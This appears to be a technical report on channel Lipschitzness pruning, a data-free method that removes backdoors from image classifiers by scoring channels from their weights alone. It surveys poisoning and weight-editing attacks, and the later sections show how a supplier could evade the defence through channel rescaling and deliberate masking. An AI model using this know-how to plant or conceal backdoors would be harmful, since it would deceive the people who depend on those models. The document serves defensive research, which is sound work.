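# Removing Backdoors by Pruning Channels Chosen from a Network's Weights Alone

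## Backdoors, channels and a defender who has only the model

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a change that the attacker chose in advance. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Most methods for removing backdoors need the original training images, or at least a few hundred clean ones. A small family of data-free methods uses only the network's stored weights. These methods compute a score for every channel (one of the feature maps that a layer produces) and delete the channels whose scores are outliers. The main example is channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*.

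### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the average error on a set of labelled images. Researchers in this field usually test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

Suppose an attacker can tamper with that training set. The attacker takes 10% of the images, overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in one corner with a fixed pattern, and changes the label of each altered image to class 0, "aeroplane". The patch covers 9 of 1,024 pixels. Zheng and colleagues used these settings for most of their CIFAR-10 experiments, with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Anyone who now trains on the mixture solves two problems at once, as Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) put it in *Reconstructive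 Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',t)\in D_b}\,\ell(f(x';\theta),t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the error on one image, $D_c$ for the clean images with their true labels $y$, and $D_b$ for the patched images with the attacker's target label $t$. The patched images show dogs, ships and frogs, and have only the patch in common. The easiest way for the network to fit their labels is to learn weights that detect the patch and push the output towards class 0. Training on the clean images keeps the rest of the network working normally. The patch is easier to learn than the real task. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes a training-time defence that can pick out poisoned images because the network fits them sooner than clean ones.

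Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Images from the target class are excluded because a correct answer on them would look like a successful attack. In the main CIFAR-10 results of Zheng and colleagues, the network with the patch backdoor had a clean accuracy of 93.86% and an ASR of 100%. Even a network with no backdoor would have an ASR slightly above zero. If it misclassifies 6% of images and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.7% of images from other classes to the target class, so a defence that lowers ASR to around 1% has removed almost all of the backdoor.

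Accuracy on clean images does not reveal a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set the pattern for this kind of attack in *BadNets*. They trained 90 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, one for every pair of source and target digit, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower, so a user who tested the models on held-out clean images would accept all 90. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%.

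### The attacks

Later attacks differ mostly in how they add the trigger to the image. The table covers the ones that matter for weight-based pruning, several of which have more than one name in the literature.

| How the trigger enters | Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | BadNets | Overwrites the same small block of pixels in each poisoned image | Training data |
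| Blended image | Blended (Blend) | Mixes a second picture, such as Hello Kitty, faintly into the whole image | Training data |
| Optimised patch | Trojan (TrojanNN) | Designs a patch that strongly excites chosen neurons, then retrains the network on it | Training process |
| Warp | WaNet | Bends the image slightly, adding no pattern | Training process |
| Per-input trigger | Input-aware (IAB, IAD) | Generates a different patch-like pattern for each image; one image's pattern fails on another | Training process |
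| Per-input trigger | SSBA | Generates a different, barely visible pattern for each image | Training data |
| Clean-label | Label-consistent (LC, CLA); Narcissus | Alters images of the target class and leaves their labels correct | Training data |
| Direct weight edit | DFBA | Rewrites the weights of one neuron in each layer except the output layer, then connects them to the output | Finished model |

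In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the network could learn to classify them by their natural features and ignore the trigger. The label-consistent attack distorts the images to make those features less useful, which leaves the trigger as the more reliable cue. Clean-label attacks poison only images from the target class, which limits how many they can use. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, affects only 1% of the images.

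DFBA involves no training. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues pick one neuron in the first layer, set its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger region, and choose trigger pixel values that maximize its activation. They then adjust its bias so that the trigger activates it and a clean image almost never does. One neuron in each middle layer amplifies the signal, and the output weights convert it into a higher score for the target class.

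The attacker also chooses where triggered images should go. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image goes to a single target class, as in the example above. In an all-to-all attack, each class moves to the next, so that class $y$ becomes $(y+1) \bmod C$, where $C$ is the number of classes: a triggered cat becomes a deer, and a triggered deer becomes a dog. The network must still use the content of a triggered image in an all-to-all attack, because the target class depends on the true class. The attack's success rate can therefore hardly exceed the clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report figures consistent with this for the all-to-all version of BadNets, with 93.89% attack success and 94.60% clean accuracy. The dependence on the true class also gives some reason to expect that an all-to-all backdoor shares more of its computation with the normal task than an all-to-one backdoor does.

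### Channels, batch normalisation and pruning

A convolutional layer takes a stack of two-dimensional maps and produces another stack. For a colour image the first stack is the red, green and blue planes. Each output map comes from one filter, a small block of weights that slides over the input. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products:

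$$z_k(i,j)=\sum_{c}\sum_{p,q} w_{k,c,p,q}\;x_c(i+p,\,j+q)+b_k$$

The index $c$ runs over the input maps, $p$ and $q$ run over the positions within the filter, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The map $z_k$ is the $k$-th channel of the layer. For example, the first layer in the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues has 16 filters of 5×5 weights and turns one 28×28 grey image into 16 maps of 24×24. A simple non-linear step follows, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Researchers on backdoors often call a whole channel a "neuron", and this report uses the two words interchangeably. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, counted 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18 against 11 million weights, so a defender who works channel by channel has a few thousand channels to judge.

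Most modern image networks put batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. It rescales each channel to a standard range and then applies a scale $\gamma_k$ and a shift $\beta_k$ that training has set:

$$\hat z_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

During training, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch of images; $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The finished model instead uses running averages of the mean and variance, stored with the weights. Batch normalisation then only multiplies the filter by $\gamma_k/\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}$ and changes the bias, so Zheng and colleagues merge it with the convolution and treat the pair as one linear layer. A filter with small weights can still have a strong effect if its multiplier is large. The stored averages also hold a little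 information about the training images, including the poisoned ones, and some other defences use them as a score.

Pruning a channel means setting its filter to zero. The architecture stays the same, but the channel's feature map becomes constant and gives later layers no information about the image. A backdoor channel is one whose removal weakens the backdoor much more than it harms clean accuracy. In one favourable case, Li and colleagues removed 41 neurons from a network with a BadNets backdoor and cut attack success from 100% to 0.20%, with no significant loss of clean accuracy.

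### The hypothesis that channels divide the work

All pruning defences assume that some channels serve the backdoor and others the normal task. This assumption is based on observations by Gu and colleagues, who found first-layer filters in their digit classifiers that appeared dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in the first layer of a larger traffic-sign network, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

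They also intervened on those neurons, which is better evidence than observing them. They multiplied the input weights of the three groups by up to 100, then retrained only the network's final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly without the multiplier and 30.8% with a multiplier of 100. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons mattered most for the trigger but also affected clean signs.

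*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced the first pruning defence based on this observation. If backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, a defender can rank the neurons of the last convolutional layer by their average activation on such images and prune from the lowest up until accuracy begins to fall. The first neurons pruned do not respond to any input, so removing them has no effect. Pruning then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, which sharply lowers attack success, and finally neurons that the normal task needs. Stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4% reduced attack success from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

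The same paper contains the main objection to the hypothesis. An attacker who expects pruning can first train a clean network, prune its dormant neurons, train what remains on poisoned data, and then put the pruned neurons back as decoys. The clean and backdoor behaviour then share the same neurons, as few as 3% of the last convolutional layer in one network. In a face recogniser attacked this way, pruning did not weaken the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Liu and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the pruned network, training it a little further on clean images. Fine-tuning updates the shared neurons because clean images activate them, and attack success on the face and speech recognisers fell to zero. A data-free defender cannot use this remedy because they have no clean images.

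Ordinary poisoning tends to make some channels serve the backdoor and others the normal task, but an attacker can avoid this separation. Li and colleagues allow for this by dividing the network's parameters into a clean set and a backdoor set that can overlap. Pruning can tolerate some overlap if enough channels matter much more to the backdoor than to the normal task. Data-free pruning must also assume that those channels look unusual from their weights alone.

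### What the defender holds

Defenders differ mainly in what they have access to. A defender who trains a model on untrusted data has the whole training set and can filter it or change the training procedure. One who receives a finished model can only inspect and repair it. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed are for finished models, and most of those in common use assume that the defender also has a small set of clean images.

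Three pruning methods that use clean images recur as points of comparison. Fine-Pruning removes the channels that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), by Wu and Wang, searches for small changes to the neurons' weights that most damage the network's performance on clean images, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to those changes. For ANP, 1% of the clean training data is enough. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), by Li and colleagues, makes the model forget its normal task using a few clean images (500 for CIFAR-10), restores the task by rescaling whole filters, and prunes the filters that were scaled down towards zero in the process.

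CLP needs less than any of these defences. Wu and colleagues list the inputs of 20 defences, and CLP is the only one that needs the backdoored model and nothing else. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare nine removal methods in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* and mark CLP as the only one that works without clean data.

Such a method is useful because many people now use models trained by others. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. Anyone can download a classifier from a public platform such as Hugging Face, add a backdoor and upload it again, and Cao and colleagues designed the DFBA attack for this route. The original provider may be unable to release the training data, for example because it consists of private photographs of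 faces. Even if a repository supplies a validation set, it may come from the same source as the model.

The strict data-free case is still somewhat extreme. Someone who plans to use a classifier usually has, or can collect, some images like those it will classify, and Abad and colleagues consider access to similar images a more realistic assumption than access to the training data. But collecting and checking labelled images takes more effort than many users of downloaded models will make, and a platform screening thousands of uploads could not do it for each one.

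A defender without data also cannot check the repair. Measuring attack success requires test images that carry the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Liu and colleagues note that even a defender with clean images cannot tell at what point pruning has disabled the backdoor. That defender can at least see when pruning begins to damage the normal task, and stop there. A defender who has only the model can measure neither attack success nor damage to the normal task. Every attack success rate in this literature comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and kept the trigger for the test.

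## How a channel's sensitivity is estimated from its weights

A nine-pixel patch can completely change a backdoored network's output, so Zheng and colleagues reasoned that some channels must react very strongly to a small change in the image. A channel's strongest possible reaction over all inputs depends only on the weights between the image and that channel, so a defender can estimate it without any images. CLP uses such an estimate to score each channel.

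### The Lipschitz constant of a network

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \qquad\text{for all } x,\,x'$$

The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $L=5$, the output can move at most five times as far as the input. The definition covers every input, including arrays of pixel values that no camera would produce.

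A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32×32 pixels in three colours). If they run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between two images is at most $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$. A 3×3 patch changes 27 values, so it moves the image by at most $\sqrt{27}\approx 5.2$. A blended trigger changes every pixel, and at 20% strength it can move the image by up to 11. A faint blended trigger can therefore move the image further than a small patch, so the channels that detect it need less amplification.

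For a linear layer $g(x)=Wx+b$, changing the input by $z$ changes the output by $Wz$, because the bias cancels. The largest value of the ratio $\lVert Wz\rVert/\lVert z\rVert$ is the spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$, which equals the largest singular value of $W$. For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has a spectral norm of 3.

ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A change that passes through several layers can grow by at most each layer's constant in turn. For a network $F$ with weight matrices $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(D)}$ and ReLU between them, this gives

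$$\lVert F\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{D}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert_2$$

The bound is usually very loose because each factor is calculated for the direction that its own layer stretches most. Suppose one layer triples the first of two coordinates and the next layer triples the second. Together they stretch every input by exactly 3, but the product of their norms is 9. The gap grows with depth. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) lists exact spectral norms between 3.8 and 17.6 for 17 convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Their product, ignoring batch normalisation and skip connections, is about $2\times10^{14}$, which is useless as a limit on how far the output can move. CLP can still work with such bounds because it only compares channels with one another.

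### The bound for one channel

Zheng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the part of the network that ends at channel $k$ of layer $l$. Only the weights of that one channel count in the last step, so

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert W_k^{(l)}\rVert_2\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2$$

They call the right-hand side the upper bound of the channel Lipschitz constant, or UCLC. In a fully connected layer, $W_k^{(l)}$ is a single row of weights, so its spectral norm is its Euclidean length.

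The product on the right, $P$, is the same for every channel $k$ in the layer, because they all receive the same input from the same earlier layers. If two channels have factors $\lVert W_k^{(l)}\rVert_2$ of 2 and 1, their bounds are $2P$ and $P$, so the first bound is twice the second whatever the value of $P$. A defender looking for unusual channels within a layer can therefore drop $P$ and compare the factors directly. This also holds for networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-18. The simple product is not the right formula for their earlier layers, but all channels in a layer still receive the same output from those layers.

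The shared factor cancels only in comparisons between channels in the same layer. A score of 2 in the third layer represents a different bound from a score of 2 in the twelfth, so CLP identifies outliers separately in each layer.

The factor cancels from the bounds, but the true constants may not be in the same order as the bounds. For example, a first layer might have two channels, one that multiplies its input by 10 and one that leaves its input unchanged. In the second layer, channel A receives the unchanged signal with weight 2, and channel B receives the amplified signal with weight 1. The first layer's norm is 10, so the bounds are 20 for A and 10 for B, while the true constants are 2 for A and 10 for B. CLP would rank A above B, although B is five times as sensitive to the image. Dropping the shared factor is sound if earlier layers amplify the signals reaching a layer's channels to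 a similar degree, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

### The reshaped filter

A convolution is linear, so it too has a matrix. For a single channel that reads 64 maps of 32×32 values, this matrix has 1,024 rows, one for each output position, and 65,536 columns, one for each input value. Almost all the entries are zero, and the rest are copies of the same 576 filter weights. Zheng and colleagues thought that building this matrix for every channel would take too much time and memory, so they used a shortcut.

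For a filter with $c$ input channels, height $h$ and width $w$, CLP arranges the weights into a small matrix with $c$ rows and $hw$ columns, here 64×9, where each row holds the weights for one input channel. It then uses the largest singular value of this matrix in place of the spectral norm of the large one. Zheng and colleagues describe this as an approximation that gave acceptable results in their experiments. Later authors often treat the approximation as the definition. Dunnett and colleagues, for example, introduce the UCLC directly as the largest singular value of the reshaped filter. In practice, "UCLC" usually means this computed score, not the bound in the inequality above.

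The earlier shortcut that Zheng and colleagues cite as a precedent arranges the weights differently. Singla and Feizi describe it as reshaping a whole layer into a matrix with one row per output channel. A single filter then becomes one long row, whose spectral norm is the length of the full weight vector. CLP's arrangement gives a smaller number whenever the input channels have different spatial patterns.

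### How far the score is from the true constant

Write $W_k$ for the reshaped filter, $\lVert w_k\rVert$ for the length of its full weight vector and $L_k$ for the true Lipschitz constant of the convolution that produces channel $k$. If the feature map is large enough to contain at least one full patch of $h\times w$ positions, then

$$\lVert W_k\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert w_k\rVert \;\le\; L_k \;\le\; \sqrt{hw}\;\lVert W_k\rVert_2$$

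The lower limit follows from an input that is zero everywhere except in one patch, which is a copy of the filter. The output at that position is the sum of the squared weights, $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, and the input has length $\lVert w_k\rVert$, so the convolution stretches this input by at least $\lVert w_k\rVert$ and the true constant must be at least that large. The spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds the length of all its entries taken together, so the spectral norm of the filter's weights cannot exceed the true constant. A 3×3 patch always fits in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the smallest maps are 4×4.

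The upper limit comes from treating any input as a sum of regular waves across the image. A convolution keeps each wave's frequency and multiplies its strength by the length of $W_k z$, where $z$ contains one complex number of size 1 for each of the $hw$ filter positions. The length of $z$ is $\sqrt{hw}$, so no wave can grow by a factor of more than $\sqrt{hw}\,\lVert W_k\rVert_2$. The same limit applies to the sum of the waves, and therefore to any input.

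Singla and Feizi proved this upper limit, along with three others based on different ways of reshaping the filter, for convolutions that wrap around at the image edge. Real networks usually pad the edge with zeros instead, and *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) derives two of the four limits for that case. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves a tighter limit for both kinds of padding, and CLP's version follows from it. Layers that skip positions (with a stride of 2, for instance) compute a subset of the same outputs, so the upper limit holds for them too.

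Four small 3×3 filters show how the score can go wrong.

| Filter | CLP's score | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| One input channel, all nine entries 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| One input channel, a single entry of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three input channels, each with a single 1 at the same position | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Three input channels, each with a single 1 at a different position | 1 | 1.73 |

The first filter adds up nine neighbouring pixels and divides by 3, so it turns a uniform image of brightness 1 into one of brightness 3. This agrees with a formula in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019), which gives a norm of $\varepsilon c k^2$ for a $k\times k$ kernel with $c$ input and $c$ output channels and all entries equal to $\varepsilon$. The value of 3 is exact for wrap-around convolutions, but drops to 2.98 with zero padding on a 32×32 map because the filter loses some input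 at the edges. The second filter only copies or shifts the image, so it cannot amplify anything. Both filters have weight vectors of length 1, and CLP gives both a score of 1.

The number CLP computes never exceeds the convolution's true constant, and for a 3×3 filter it can be as low as a third of it, so it is not an upper bound, despite its name. Multiplying every score by $\sqrt{hw}$ would restore a valid bound but would not change which channels CLP prunes, since all filters in a layer have the same height and width. The larger problem is that the error varies between filters, so two channels with equal scores can differ threefold in sensitivity. The error is largest when the weights follow a single wave, such as the uniform filter or a checkerboard of $+1/3$ and $-1/3$, both of which have a true constant of 3. There is no error for 1×1 filters, where $\sqrt{hw}=1$.

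Singla and Feizi's measurements on the trained ResNet-18 give some idea of the error in practice. One of their four reshaped matrices stacks the transposes of CLP's small matrices for all the filters in a layer. In the sixteen layers with 3×3 filters, the exact norm is 1.5 to 2.95 times this matrix's norm, and the ratio is highest in the deepest layers. These figures show that errors of this size occur, but because they are for whole layers, they don't show how much the error varies among the filters of one layer.

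The exact constant for a single filter is not hard to compute. For wrap-around convolutions, the exact method takes a Fourier transform of the filter weights and finds the spectral norm of one matrix per frequency, which is slow for a whole layer. A single filter has one output channel, so each matrix is a single row and its spectral norm is the row's length. A defender would need one small Fourier transform per input channel and would not have to compute singular values. Zheng and colleagues did not report whether exact constants would select better channels.

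### Batch normalisation in the score

Since CLP merges batch normalisation with the convolution, the multiplier $\gamma_k/\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}$ also scales the filter's largest singular value. The sign of the multiplier does not matter for sensitivity. The full score is

$$S_k \;=\; \frac{|\gamma_k|}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}\;\lVert W_k\rVert_2$$

The running variance $\sigma_k^2$ is unrelated to singular values. If two filters both have a spectral norm of 1 and $\gamma_k=1$, but their running variances are 1 and 0.01, their scores are 1 and about 10.

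Without the multiplier, the score would mean little in a network with batch normalisation. If training made a filter ten times larger, its outputs would be ten times larger and their variance a hundred times larger. Normalisation would divide out the increase, so the network would compute the same function. The filter's raw norm would be ten times higher, but $S_k$ would be the same apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$.

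CLP is data-free in that the defender needs no images, but its score depends on the training data, poisoned images included, through the running variance. This may help to expose a backdoor. If a channel outputs 0 on clean images and $m$ on triggered images, which make up a share $\rho$ of the training set, its variance is $\rho(1-\rho)m^2$, and normalisation rescales the gap between the two outputs to $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. This gap is 2 for a feature present in half of the images, 3.3 at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 10 at a rate of 1%. Rarer features are therefore amplified more, unless training compensates with a smaller $\gamma_k$. Real channels are rarely so clear-cut, and a rare but harmless feature would get the same boost, but this toy calculation suggests why a channel that reacts to a trigger might have a high score even if its filter weights are of ordinary size.

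### Equal functions with different scores

A channel's score depends on the network's parameters, but networks with different parameters can compute exactly the same function. For any positive number $a$, $\text{ReLU}(az)=a\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. So if we multiply channel $k$'s scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$ by $a$, and divide the next layer's weights on that channel by $a$, the factors cancel. The predictions, and therefore clean accuracy and attack success rate, stay the same, but the channel's score is multiplied by $a$.

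For example, if a backdoor channel has a score of 5 in a layer where the other channels score near 1, setting $a=1/5$ lowers its score to 1, and the backdoor works exactly as before. The change increases some weights in the next layer, which could raise scores there. But anyone with write access to the model can work from the first layer to the last, rescaling every channel in each layer to the same score. In a network without skip connections, this leaves no outliers in any convolutional layer. Skip connections restrict the procedure, because a channel that several layers add to must have the same factor in all of them. In ResNet-18, the first convolution of each block can still be rescaled freely. Rescaling can also turn a harmless channel into an outlier.

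Researchers who prune networks for speed have met a version of this problem. In *Feature Variance Ratio-Guided Channel Pruning for Deep Convolutional Network Acceleration*, He, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that the size of a channel's parameters in modern networks can vary independently of its importance, and they propose a criterion based on correlation instead. Rescaling a channel by a positive constant does not change its correlations with other quantities, but measuring those correlations requires running images through the network, which a defender without data cannot do.

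CLP therefore relies on the scales that ordinary training happens to produce. These may be informative because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which Singla and Feizi note also keeps singular values small. Suppose a channel's incoming weights have length $p$ and its outgoing weights have length $q$. Multiplying the incoming weights by $a$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $a$ changes their contribution to the penalty to $a^2p^2+q^2/a^2$, which is smallest when both sets of weights have length $\sqrt{pq}$. So under weight decay, a channel with a strong overall effect should tend to have large incoming weights and a high score. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because with batch normalisation the size of the raw filter no longer affects the function.

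The dependence on ordinary training matters more when an attacker distributes a finished model than when they only poison a dataset, because the supplier of a model can choose its scales freely. An attacker who poisons a dataset has no direct control over the scales, since the victim does the training. Models from unknown suppliers are also the main reason for wanting a data-free defence.

### The objection in the BAN paper

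Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, present a rival method that detects backdoors by adding adversarial noise to a model's neurons and needs a small set of clean images. In an appendix, they criticise the theory behind CLP. They argue that it depends on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and that Zheng and colleagues bound each channel's constant without thoroughly discussing how the two are related. They add that Lipschitz constants have to be approximated in practice, which usually leads to overestimates. Zheng and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly.

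The squared change in a layer's output is the sum of the squared changes in its channels, which supplies part of the missing relation. The Lipschitz constant of the network up to that layer is therefore at least the largest channel constant and at most the square root of the sum of the squared channel constants. Removing the most sensitive channel lowers this upper limit. But the network's output also depends on what later layers do with the channel, and the UCLC doesn't include the channel's outgoing weights. A channel that no later layer uses could have a large constant and no effect on any prediction. The objection is fair on this point, because a high channel constant shows that the channel could react strongly to some input, but not whether the prediction would change.

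Xu and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the difficulty of estimating the constant from observed data, citing *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues make a somewhat different argument, that the theoretical constant is too high because real data never fill the whole input space. The direction that a layer would stretch most may not appear in any real image. They define an empirical Lipschitz constant as the largest stretch over a set of observed inputs, which can never exceed the theoretical constant.

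A defender without data has no inputs to observe and must use the theoretical constant. This can help with backdoors, because ordinary images do not contain the trigger, and a channel that detects it may be highly sensitive in directions that an empirical constant on clean images would miss. But the theoretical constant includes every unused direction, and only a few of them relate to a trigger. CLP only compares channels within a layer, so overestimation would harm it if the degree differed between channels, as with channels A and B above, but not if it were uniform.

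The closest thing to an answer comes from work on federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model and a central server combines them. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, who do not mention the BAN paper, score neurons in much the same way as CLP does, with the reshaped filter and the factor $|\gamma/\sigma|$ for batch normalisation. They prove that the average change that a trigger causes in a neuron is no larger than

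$$\lVert f_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}}\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\lVert f^{(i)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_x\lVert x-\delta(x)\rVert$$

where $f^{(i)}$ is the function computed by layer $i$, $f_k^{(l)}$ is its counterpart for neuron $k$ of layer $l$, and $\delta(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. The proof applies the Lipschitz inequality one layer at a time. Wan and colleagues then drop the shared factors, as Zheng and colleagues do, and present the theorem as a guarantee that CLP lacked.

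If the bound for a neuron is low, no small trigger can change its output much, but if the bound is high, a trigger may change it a great deal or not at all. Wan and colleagues say that the bound reasonably reflects the actual changes, but the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also does not cover the number they compute, because the reshaped norm can be smaller than the true constant. They consider pruning by individual scores inherently imprecise, and use the highest 5% of scores in each layer only to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

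*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the BAN paper, includes the UCLC among its measures of how visible a backdoor is in a model's parameters. It also multiplies the UCLC by the trigger-activated change, the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added, to find channels that both respond to the trigger and influence later layers. The UCLC is used here as the measure of influence, although its formula contains only the weights leading into a channel. That interpretation depends on training having kept incoming and outgoing weights in proportion. The trigger-activated change can be calculated only by someone who already has the trigger.

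## Choosing the cut-off and deleting channels without data

Once every channel has a score, CLP uses one rule with a single adjustable number to identify the scores that are too high, without further training.

### From scores to a repaired model

For a layer with $K$ channels and scores $S_1,\dots,S_K$, CLP computes the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(S_k-\mu)^2}$$

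CLP then marks every channel with $S_k>\mu+u\,s$. The threshold multiplier $u$ is the same for all layers. If a layer's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the cut-off at $u=3$ is 1.6. After processing all the convolutional layers, it sets the marked filters to zero and stops.

A channel's score depends only on its own filter and batch normalisation, so deleting one channel does not change the score of any other. This can cause unnecessary pruning. A filter may have a high score because of its weights on a channel that CLP has deleted from the previous layer. Those weights no longer carry any information about the image, but CLP still includes them in the score.

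Zheng and colleagues describe the cut-off as the usual threshold for outliers in a Gaussian distribution. If the scores of a clean ResNet-18 were Gaussian, about 0.13% of its roughly 4,800 channels, or six or seven, would score above the cut-off at $u=3$. At $u=5$, almost certainly none would. Real scores cannot be negative and may have a long upper tail, so these figures are only a rough guide.

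Running CLP on a ResNet-18 took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. The four methods that Zheng and colleagues compared it with took between 12.35 seconds (fine-tuning) and 25.68 seconds on a graphics card, using 500 images. Most of CLP's computation goes into the scores, which do not depend on $u$, so a defender can produce a differently pruned model for every value of $u$ with almost no extra computation, but it is hard to know which one to keep.

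### How backdoor channels can hide one another

A backdoor may raise the scores of several channels in the same layer, which also raises the mean and standard deviation that CLP compares those scores with. Statisticians call this effect masking.

Suppose $m$ of the $K$ channels have the score $a+d$ and all the others have the score $a$. With $p=m/K$, the mean is $a+pd$ and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The distance of each raised channel from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

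$$\frac{(a+d)-(a+pd)}{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=\sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m}}$$

The gap $d$ cancels, so in this simple case channels that score a hundred times as high as the rest are no easier to detect than channels that score 10% higher. CLP prunes them if $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}>u$, that is, if they make up less than $1/(1+u^2)$ of the layer. This limit is 1/10 at $u=3$, 1/26 at $u=5$ and 1/82 at $u=9$. The table gives the largest number of channels that CLP can prune from layers of the widths used in ResNet-18 and VGG-16, an older design without skip connections.

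| Channels in the layer | $u=3$ | $u=5$ | $u=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 128 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| 512 | 51 | 19 | 6 |

If six channels in a 64-channel layer are raised, they lie 3.1 standard deviations above the mean and CLP at $u=3$ prunes them all, but if seven are raised, they lie only 2.9 above it and CLP prunes none. At $u=9$, CLP never prunes a channel in a 64-channel layer, because even a single outlier can be at most $\sqrt{63}\approx7.9$ standard deviations above the mean.

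The numbers in the table are upper limits for any set of scores. If $m$ channels score on average $g$ above the layer's mean, the others must score on average $mg/(K-m)$ below it, so the variance is at least $mg^2/(K-m)$. This means $g$ is at most $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}$ standard deviations. The lowest score among the $m$ channels cannot exceed their average, so the same limit applies to it. This is a form of Cantelli's inequality.

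Real layers usually fall short of these limits because ordinary channels differ from one another, which increases the standard deviation. Suppose the ordinary channels in a 64-channel layer have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the backdoor channels all score 2. If there are four backdoor channels, each is 3.02 standard deviations above the layer's mean, and CLP at $u=3$ prunes them all. If there are five, each is only 2.79 standard deviations above the mean, and CLP prunes none of them. The gap between backdoor and ordinary scores now matters too, since a larger gap makes the ordinary variation less important.

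If the backdoor channels have unequal scores, CLP may remove only some of them. For example, if one backdoor channel in a layer scores 5 and four others score 2, the cut-off is about 2.86, so CLP prunes only the first. A second pass over the remaining 63 channels would narrowly catch the other four, but CLP makes only one pass. A cut-off based on the median would also resist masking better, because the median moves little until nearly half of the layer's channels have raised scores.

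The supplier of a finished model can cause masking on purpose by rescaling channels and compensating in the next layer, even without knowing which channels serve the backdoor. If a little over a tenth of a layer's channels have the same very high score, CLP at $u=3$ prunes nothing in that layer.

### Sweeps of the threshold

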